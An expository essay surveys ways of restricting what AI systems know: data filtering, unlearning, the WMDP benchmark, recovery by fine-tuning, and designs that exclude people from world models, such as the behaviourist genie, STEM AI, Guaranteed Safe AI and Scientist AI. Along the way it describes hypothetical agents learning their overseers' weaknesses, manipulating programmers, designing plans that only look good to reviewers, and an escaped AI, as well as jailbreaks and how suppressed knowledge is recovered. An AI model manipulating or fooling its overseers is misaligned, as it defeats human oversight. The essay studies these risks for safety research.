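# Restricting what an AI agent knows: omission by construction, data filtering and unlearning

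## What it means for an AI system not to know something

Companies try to keep AI systems from doing harm with measures such as training them to refuse certain requests and filtering their inputs and outputs. Restricting what a system knows is an earlier safeguard. If the system lacks the information that a harmful task requires, a user who gets past the refusals gains little. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post from a research group that releases open models, explains that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses. Here, "know" means only that a system can use a piece of information to answer or to act, not that it understands the information.

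### How a language model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. At each token, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable next time. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. For example, predicting "Paris" after "The capital of France is" improves the model's score, so after enough similar sentences the weights encode the fact.

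*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two estimates of how much a model can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly two to three gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), recall improves with the size of the model and with how often a fact occurs in the training text, and models capture rarely mentioned facts poorly. It is less clear where a model stores facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to evidence that they concentrate in particular layers of the network, but this is far from enough to find and remove a single fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can delete an item from a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database.

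Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. It seems to add less knowledge than pretraining does. The research surveyed in *The Future of Facts* suggests that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, sometimes inventing others in the process, and that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to use what it learned in pretraining. Much of the argument about restricting knowledge depends on this difference, because a little fine-tuning may restore knowledge that was only suppressed, while adding knowledge the model never learned takes substantial training.

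The prompt is the text a model receives while in use, such as the user's question, attached documents and web search results. It doesn't change the weights, and it is gone when the conversation ends. During the conversation, though, a capable model can use it much as it uses what it learned in training. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, therefore define knowledge as whatever information is available to the model, whether from its weights, its prompt or a source it can search. If only the weights are restricted, the model may still get the information from its prompt or a search.

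### Three places to intervene

Suppose a library wants an assistant that knows nothing about the Harry Potter novels. It could intervene at three points.

The earliest point at which to restrict what the assistant knows is its design. The library's programmers could write out the assistant's world model (the part that represents how things are and what follows from actions) as a list of readable facts and rules about authors, titles, shelf numbers and loan periods. The list has no place for plots or characters, so nothing about Hogwarts can get in, and anyone can check this by reading it. This approach, called omission by construction, suits a system with an explicit world model. It is less clear how to apply it to learned weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

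If the library prefers a language model, it can use data filtering, which means deleting every document about Harry Potter from the training text before training the model. A cutoff date is a blunter filter that excludes Harry Potter along with everything else written later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They also removed library stamps and web addresses that digitisation had added, and built a new list of word pieces because a modern list would contain modern vocabulary. For fine-tuning, they accepted a reply only if its words, apart from a few function words such as "the", came from the pre-1913 passage it was based on.

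Unlearning is done after training and takes far less compute than pretraining. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to remove the Harry Potter novels from Meta's Llama 2 in about one hour, whereas pretraining the model had taken more than 184,000 hours of processor time. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books to find the words whose probability rose most. Next they replaced about 1,500 expressions specific to the books with generic ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text. They then fine-tuned the model to make those same predictions when given the real text. Asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the altered model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on general tests barely changed.

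Filtering also supplies the standard for judging unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, restate the classical definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and R the rest. Unlearning is exact when

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R),

that is, when the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on F. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights.) Approximate unlearning allows some distance between the two, up to a fixed tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for this and complain, with reason, that much of the literature uses it for anything that makes a model stop giving certain answers. The looser use has stuck all the same, and it covers both real removal and mere silence.

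### Four states behind one wrong answer

A chatbot that cannot name Harry Potter's best friends may be in any of four states, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to determine which one.

The information may be absent from the system, but this is hard to establish. When Luo and colleagues quizzed one fine-tuned version of TypewriterLM on 1,168 events from after its 1913 cutoff, it gave a correct date and description for 0.1 percent of them. It did so for only 6.2 percent of events from before the cutoff, which its training text could have covered, so a failure to recall something is weak evidence that the information is absent. A few later events had also slipped into the training text. The researchers traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a flaw in library records, which could date every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began.

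A model can also hold information without showing it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested Eldan and Russinovich's altered model on trivia questions and found that it did about as well as the original. Probes, small programs that try to read answers off a model's internal activity, also extracted the knowledge about equally well from both. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) suggests that this happens because the last stage of a model, which turns internal activity into words, can become insensitive to a subject while earlier stages still encode it. Some researchers accept this and aim only to stop the model from revealing the information. *SoK* (2025), a survey, treats such "suppression-intended" methods as the pragmatic choice, arguing that thorough removal often means changing all of a model's parameters and may make the model less useful.

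In other cases the information is absent but the system can work it out. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. If "tiger" is deleted, the model keeps every ingredient of the concept because it needs them for cats and zebras, and a user can restore the concept by describing the animal. Removing the ingredients too would ruin the model's concept of a zebra. This problem is called inference leakage, and how serious it is depends on the subject. Nobody could deduce the name of Harry Potter's owl from the rest of English literature, since an author made it up, but the parts of a science constrain one another, so a missing part can sometimes be deduced from the others. Yoon and colleagues raise a related question about how far a deletion extends.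 They ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Finally, information that is absent from the weights may be supplied at run time. A model can answer questions about the novel if someone pastes a chapter into the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Shumailov and colleagues argue that run-time supply defeats even exact unlearning, because a model can use material in its prompt that it never saw in training. Some designers use run-time supply deliberately. *Co-LMLM* describes a model that learns during pretraining to fetch facts from a separate index, so that its makers can edit the facts without changing the weights. EleutherAI suggests that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive science, while keeping that science out of the model's weights.

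### Who wants the limits, and against what

Bogen and colleagues trace interest in unlearning first to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have personal data erased, and later to disputes over copyright. The safety uses came afterwards and involve rather different opponents.

One threat is a user who misuses a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and is reached through an app or a programming interface. The user can send prompts, and sometimes data for fine-tuning, but cannot access the weights. The company can monitor use, add filters or withdraw the model. Missing knowledge adds another layer of protection, useful mainly when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals.

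Most of those layers disappear with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, switch off the filters and train the model further. The developer also cannot recall the model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made its hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Gaps in a model's knowledge at least come with the downloaded weights, which explains why people who release open models are so interested in filtering training data.

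The remaining worry is what an agent, a system that pursues tasks over many steps, might do without any malicious user if it knows its overseers' habits and weaknesses or how its operators would shut it down. Some proposals, including epistemic exclusion, would keep such subjects out of the agent's world model altogether. This looks harder than keeping out a branch of virology, because people and computers turn up in nearly all text and an agent observes both as it works. The agent may also infer the missing knowledge without being prompted by an attacker, so the cases where knowledge can be derived or looked up matter more here than they do for misuse.

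### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Most experiments on misuse rely on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An earlier version of the test had 4,157. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing averages 25 percent.

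The public questions test only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A public list of questions about how to build weapons would be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked instead about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, and removed any questions that reviewers judged sensitive. The removed questions included 122 on biology, which they kept private. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge, though it comes from only two models.

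Li and colleagues say that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but that a high score does not make it dangerous, since building a weapon also takes the reasoning to put the steps together. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind EleutherAI's post, that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, so they tested their filtered models on subsets that are harder to game. Researchers still use the benchmark, recently in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

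### What to forget, what to keep, and the price of getting it back

Every restriction on a model's knowledge involves a forget domain, the subject the model is meant not to know, and a retain domain, which is everything else. In unlearning the two often appear as competing terms in a single formula. Li and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, minimise

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The first term falls as the model's internal activity on hazardous text moves towards that of a novice. The second rises as its activity on harmless text drifts from the original, and α sets how much that drift counts. Applied to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Within MMLU, accuracy held up in college biology but dropped sharply in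 introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget domain.

Someone has to decide where to draw the line between the two domains, and the answer is seldom obvious. For the library, they would have to decide whether reviews and parodies of the novels count. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about Spiderman. A developer who removes the copyrighted images may leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but removing everything red, blue or spider-like would discard far too much.

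Since the missing knowledge exists elsewhere in the world, a determined person can usually teach it to a model again. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. So the useful measure is how much data, computing or money it takes to bring a restricted model up to the level of an unrestricted one. If the knowledge was only suppressed, the amount may be trivial. At the other extreme, it approaches what it takes to train an unrestricted model from scratch, and beyond that point nobody would bother with the restricted one. The amount also depends on who is retraining the model, because a person who already has a large collection of specialist papers needs to obtain less data.

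Recovery cost measures only the effort of changing the weights. If a web search can find the missing text and the model can read it, a user may not need to retrain the model. However, O'Brien and colleagues observe that the user could have run the same search without the model, so the model probably adds little.

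## Proposals for agents whose model of the world leaves things out

Measuring the effort needed to recover missing knowledge is of little use for judging an agent that could learn about its overseers just by watching them work. Since 2015, several researchers have described agents whose world models would leave out people, the agents' own programmers, or nearly everything beyond a narrow task. Most of these designs exist only as arguments. Some similar-sounding proposals limit something other than what the agent knows.

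### The basement and the number 333

The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the most general form of the idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. An AI with an epistemic exclusion does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it using only a restricted class of models too crude to give the best possible predictions. If the AI can inspect and rewrite itself, the exclusion must also be what Yudkowsky calls reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would leave it in place.

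Leaving one thing out of an AI's model of the world is hard because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. Suppose the AI has to predict your electricity bill, which depends partly on an old freezer in the basement. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the AI will probably come to rely on an internal quantity that tracks the freezer's consumption. Nobody would label that quantity "basement", but it would serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky expects many simple attempts at exclusion to fail in this way, with the AI building a substitute that isn't technically a model of the excluded thing.

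Mathematical facts are connected even more strictly. An AI that was a superb mathematician but never found out whether 333 is prime could not multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the result would show that 333 is not prime. It would also have to ignore "casting out nines", the schoolroom method of checking a number by adding up its digits. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 9 divides it. Each ban removes a piece of ordinary arithmetic and still leaves many other ways to find the answer.

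In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. He conceded at the end of the same entry, however, that a practical exclusion may not have to meet the standard of the basement puzzle, which requires perfect prediction of everything else and complete ignorance of the basement. If the aim is to keep an AI from manipulating its programmers, it may do no harm for the AI to have a crude picture of them, and the developer may accept worse predictions on other subjects. This seems right, but the developer would then need a way to measure whether the picture is crude enough, and Yudkowsky does not offer one.

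### A genie that does not model minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki about AI safety, applies the idea to minds. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviourist genie could come to understand materials and machines extremely well, but it would represent minds only with a short list of simple, approved models. It would have no detailed picture of human beings, its programmers, other AIs or itself.

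The reasons for leaving things out of an agent's model vary. An AI with a good model of its programmers could manipulate them, and one that understands its own workings is better placed to improve itself. Another worry, called "mindcrime", is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI could mistreat someone just by simulating them.

Arbital suggests two kinds of implementation. In one, the AI has a clean design and may modify itself, but a detector identifies when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and passes it to the approved models. The detector would have to catch every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything humans partly affect, which covers traffic, prices, farmland and most of what happens on the earth's surface. To prevent mindcrime, the AI would also need a test that certifies that a computation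 is not a person. Nobody knows how to write such a test, which would need to have no loopholes and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work.

The other implementation is an AI that cannot improve itself and runs on algorithms its programmers understand. Human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may model it, so they can never approve "strategies for manipulating programmers". This is close to omission by construction, since the monitors exclude a subject by not adding it. It works only if nothing gets around the list of approved subjects, even by accident, and if the monitors can keep up. An agent that tried to open a new human-related subject every second would overwhelm them. The approach also requires an AI whose subjects people can list, which rules out today's language models.

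A subject is harder to exclude when more of the AI's model of the world depends on it. The Arbital entry also proposes leaving out distant alien civilisations, which it says should be comparatively easy. Nobody has ever seen one, so nothing else in the model should depend on them. People are harder to leave out because much of the model does depend on them.

The entry concedes that the restriction is very severe. A behaviourist genie could not help much in working out what people value, and its makers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie. A commenter on the entry would be shocked if anyone accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also doubts that the restriction would make an AI much safer, since an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people must already have something deeply wrong with it. This last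 point is good but not conclusive, because developers may not know that something is wrong, and an AI that knows little about people might do less damage in the meantime.

### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) think researchers should put more effort into safety approaches that work without human models. They use "human model" to mean any part of a system that learns to predict what people want, approve of or do. Much safety research depends on such models because human values are hard to write down and it seems easier to have the AI learn them.

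Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Before using it for the real city, the operators run it on data from invented cities and inspect the plans, which look good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no way to design plans just to look good to people. If it has also learned what reviewers tend to like, it may have found a plan that suits the reviewers better than the passengers. The inspection cannot reveal this, because it relies on the same human judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy.

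Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. Human models raise the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the people who audit them, which is to say that each tells you more about the other. What the operators care about is the conditional probability

P(the plan is good | the plan looks good),

and this is higher when the AI's knowledge is mostly about what makes a plan good. The comparison they offer is with a student who revises from past exam papers. The better the student does, the less the score reveals about knowledge of the subject.

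Leaving people out of an AI's model does not fully solve the problem. When a plan fails the inspection, the operators will debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose faults happen to be hidden from them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection for hidden faults weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas an AI with a human model can search for plausible-looking plans every time it runs.

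They also argue that keeping an AI ignorant of people limits the damage from bugs. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the AI minimises the quantity it should maximise. If that quantity is the number of puzzles solved, the AI is merely useless, but if it is a detailed measure of what people want, the AI works towards the opposite. A bug could also turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them, because manipulation mostly requires a good psychological model. If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, other parties can also threaten those values to influence it.

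Most of the objections to this appear in the same essay. A transit system is for people, so even stating the task involves describing them. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. If the agent has no model of what people mean, someone has to write its objective out exactly, and written objectives usually leave out something people care about. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well. It is also unclear how a machine that excels at proving theorems but knows nothing about human values would lead to a better future.

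Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim to have settled the matter, but they conclude that an AI should model people very well or not at all, so designers should decide early which to aim for. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since taken almost entirely the second approach, and their most capable systems learn from human text.

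### Engineering without people

STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, turns the argument into a training plan. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. A model with no picture of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. The proposer acknowledged, however, that a model that thinks only about permitted subjects might still build a second model that thinks about others.

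The main dispute is whether such a model could do useful engineering. To design a faster processor, for example, the AI would need to know in detail how existing chip factories work, what tools are on the market, how compilers behave and what customers would accept as a working processor. A fully capable AI could also buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Hardly any of this is possible if the AI cannot know about people, markets and institutions. A stricter version of the idea would admit only training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like beings had built the AI and atoms obeyed Niels Bohr's early, inaccurate model. This would hide humanity thoroughly, but the resulting AI would be of little use in the chemical industry.

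Defenders can point to valuable problems that don't require knowledge of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, works without a theory of human psychology. If the main benefits of advanced AI come from problems like that one, excluding people may sacrifice little. Partial exclusion would also help, since steering AI towards physics and away from sales and marketing would reduce what it learns about persuasion. These are fair replies, but they support building a collection of specialised tools better than they support building a general-purpose engineer.

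Another objection is that hiding people from a model limits how developers can supervise it. Developers may want to judge a model's reasoning as well as its answers, but feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about the people who give it. A developer who wants to hide people from a physics model would therefore have to grade only its results, and would lose one way of noticing that it had learned to reason badly. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts oversight. Someone who expects that researchers will eventually be able to tell a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but never honest help from skilled manipulation, should favour exclusion. People who are more hopeful about oversight will want to keep supervising the model's reasoning.

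STEM AI is still only a plan. Its proposer pointed out that even a successful version could not help with research on aligning other AI systems, because that work involves thinking about people. It might therefore speed up development of the technology for building dangerous AI without improving anyone's ability to control it.

Another proposal restricts how an AI can communicate, but not what it knows. Developers would translate a large scientific library into Sumerian, a language extinct for about 4,000 years, and train a scientist AI on nothing else. A second, less capable AI would translate its output into English, but only when the subject was medical research. The scientist AI could not easily manipulate its operators, and if it escaped onto the internet, its use of Sumerian would make it easy to detect. It would still learn any dangerous science in the library. Its proposers offered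 the scheme to prompt further thought, and the closest thing to a test is a small project that trained a model to translate Sumerian into English.

### Guaranteed Safe AI, and whose knowledge it limits

In the genie and in STEM AI, the system that does the work is also the one that lacks the knowledge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) separates these roles. Its framework has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to show that the AI, or a particular output from it, satisfies the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the AI's outputs, not their effects on people.

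Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against models of their own |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full |
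| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for some controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know the surroundings well. This may be impossible for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to produce much of the model. They suggest having language models write it as program code, which people can inspect. From Level 3 upwards, such a model is an explicit world model in the full sense, and an auditor could confirm that a subject is missing from it.

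But this is the verifier's model. The framework does not restrict how developers build the AI being checked, which may remain uninterpretable as long as its outputs pass. Its training data could include the whole internet, and it may know a great deal about virology, its operators and the verifier that the audited model leaves out. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore restricts what an AI can do without setting a general limit on its knowledge.

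The audited model can be incomplete, since it needs only as much detail as the specification calls for. The designers of a power-grid controller, for example, can leave out literature and most of biology. But the model tends to need more detail on anything to do with safety, because the definition requires it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. One of the paper's examples is a screening system for companies that make DNA to order. To reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, the system needs a world model that relates molecular structures to disease, which is close to the knowledge that developers try to filter out of language models.

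In many cases, the model has to include people too. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they propose listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Verifying a self-driving car would then mean allowing for pedestrians who step into the road, without needing a theory of why they do. This is perhaps the most practical crude model of minds in any of these proposals, although it doesn't stop the car's own software from learning a much better one.

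A guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. In the paper's simplest illustration, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, this comes to about 37 percent. Critics may say that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI could hardly carry out elaborate and dangerous plans unless accurate models were possible. But even if an AI could have such a model, people might still be unable to read it. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can argue about them.

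The paper does describe one AI whose own knowledge is limited. Proving things about complicated systems takes a lot of expert labour, which the paper proposes to automate with an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs. Developers would train the agent on mathematics and computer science alone, so it should have no significant knowledge of the outside world and less potential to seek power. This is a smaller and more plausible version of STEM AI, because the task is self-contained. But the claim that the agent would lack significant knowledge of the outside world seems optimistic, because the plan is to process all of the computer science literature, which includes a good deal about hacking, computer networks and AI systems.

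### How ARIA's programme changed its aim

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The most direct attempt to carry it out came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The first thesis of ARIA's programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the parts of the world relevant to a task, and teams of people would audit it. Dalrymple did not want people to fix the model's categories in advance, as the builders of Cyc, a hand-written database of common sense, had done. Other AI systems would search for proofs of safety. These systems could be black boxes, because a simple program can check a proof regardless of how it was found.

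The thesis promised a demonstration in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. The larger hope was that governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only with gatekeepers, if they came to believe that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of its unrestricted economic value in the meantime.

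ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that several AI models in a row had exceeded expectations, and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would therefore probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award.

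Ammann set out the new aim in version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, written in May 2026. One reason for the change is again the speed of AI progress, which led the programme to move the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce software and other systems that come with machine-checked proofs. Its first focus is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

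This moves the programme further from restricting what an AI knows. A formal model now describes the thing being built, such as a firewall or a power grid, and the AI that builds it may know anything. The change isn't evidence that a gatekeeper would fail, since ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before the main phase began. One funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, built a library and mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Those models are explicit world models of a narrow domain, but they are far from a gatekeeper that controls a powerful agent. According to ARIA's current programme page, the total budget is £59 million, and the agency is inviting teams to build verified security software, which a separate team will then attack.

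### Scientist AI, which leaves understanding unlimited

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also proposed a design that does not rely on ignorance as a safeguard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act in the world. The proposed design, Scientist AI, would limit goal-directedness and affordances but keep intelligence intact, whereas the behaviourist genie gives up some intelligence. Scientist AI would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

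The nonprofit LawZero is developing the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues want it to explain everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of people and other AIs, with understanding of "arbitrary depth and scope". They compare it to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without preferring any outcome.

The developers keep preferences out mostly through training. They first rewrite the training text so that each claim has a source. "The earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain person said so, which is true even though the claim is false. A component called the estimator learns to assign probabilities to statements. Its training never includes feedback on how its answers affected the world, so it gets no reward for steering events. A second component, the generator, proposes explanations and hypotheses more freely,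 and the estimator evaluates them. The generator also has to state its causal theories in a form that people can inspect, which would make parts of the world model explicit.

This design does nothing to keep dangerous knowledge out of the system. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse it, so they would restrict who can use it and what they can ask. Users could not ask how an agent would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do in their position, and another copy of the system would filter out harmful questions. Like other controls on a hosted model, these restrictions would offer very little protection if someone released or stole the weights.

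One reason to accept that risk is that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes could work for any agent, however its developers had built it. A guardrail that estimates whether an action will harm people needs to know how people come to harm, just as the DNA screening system needs to know about disease. Leaving dangerous subjects out of the guardrail would therefore defeat its purpose, even though it might make sense to leave them out of the agent.

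The design has a weakness that a fully audited world model would avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places Bengio's approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passes further checks. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine, so there is no tractable theory for proving general results about either. In July 2026 the developers released a mathematical framework for their safety case, announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A theory of how a predictor without goals should behave does not show that a particular trained network fits the theory. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. They list as an open problem how to predict accurately what would happen if the system gave a different answer.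 Their method of keeping goals out of the estimator depends on these predictions.

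## The record of systems whose knowledge was written out by hand

World models learned as network weights, including those in the near-term plans for Scientist AI, are hard to check for omissions. Older AI systems didn't have this problem, because from the 1970s onwards programmers wrote out their knowledge as explicit facts and rules. At least one of these systems did well enough to compete with medical specialists. These hand-written systems provide most of the practical evidence about omission by construction, although their designers were rarely trying to leave out anything dangerous.

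### A small rule-based system

The library that wanted an assistant with no knowledge of Harry Potter could build one from three parts. The first is a list of facts:

- Ann has borrowed *Middlemarch*.
- The due date of *Middlemarch* is 1 March.
- Today is 10 March.

The second is a list of rules:

- If a person has borrowed a book and its due date has passed, that person has an overdue book.
- If a person has an overdue book, that person may not borrow another.

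The third is an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts and contains no information about libraries. Suppose a librarian asks whether Ann may borrow another book. The engine looks for a rule that would settle the question and finds the second one, which depends on whether Ann has an overdue book. To find that out, it applies the first rule, and the facts satisfy both of its conditions. The engine concludes that Ann may not borrow a book, although nobody typed that in, and it can print the two rules as its explanation.

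The system can lack knowledge in two ways. If the librarian asks whether Ben has borrowed *Middlemarch*, the system has the terms to represent the question but no matching fact. Databases and rule-based systems commonly answer "no" because they rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the system cannot derive as false. This is reasonable for loans, since the library records every one. Under the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown". If the librarian instead asks who Harry Potter's best friends are, the system returns an error because it has no terms for characters or friendship and so cannot represent the question.

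The difference matters to anyone who wants to omit dangerous knowledge. A system might tell warehouse staff which chemicals they must not store together, and its designers might leave out one pair because the reaction between them is hazardous information. When someone asks about that pair, the system cannot derive that they are incompatible, so under the closed-world assumption it reports that they can share a shelf. Removing the chemicals from the vocabulary would prevent this false reassurance, but the system could then give no advice on storing them safely.

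### MYCIN, an expert with no concept of a doctor

MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford University program, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for blood infections and meningitis. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by its builders, MYCIN had 450 rules, about 1,000 further facts in tables, and a list of 120 organisms that might be causing an infection. One rule, printed in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, applies to bacterial meningitis when the laboratory has seen no organisms in the stained sample. If the patient has been seriously burned, the rule adds evidence of strength 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is the cause. These strengths were experts' rough judgements, not true probabilities.

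Doctors could type WHY to see the rule behind any question MYCIN asked, or HOW to see the basis for an earlier conclusion. They could also search the rules by subject. In the typescript, a user asks how MYCIN uses the type of infection and gets back the numbers of all 37 rules that refer to it. The same kind of search can show that a subject is not in the system, if it appears in none of the rules or tables.

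*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) lists what MYCIN could represent, which was bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The program had no representation of doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN collected many details about a patient but could not compare one patient with another, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from experience. It resembles a tiny version of Arbital's behaviourist genie, a technical expert with no model of the people who consult it, but only by accident. MYCIN's builders left these things out because choosing an antibiotic did not seem to require them.

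MYCIN did its job well despite the omissions. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The treatment that the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer program was involved.

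The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN also chose drugs that would work against the actual cause in every treatable case, which only four of the other nine prescribers did. It beat the best of the Stanford specialists by two ratings out of 80, which suggests it was about as good as they were. But all the cases were meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered in detail. The study therefore shows that a system can leave out nearly everything outside its subject and still perform like an expert within it.

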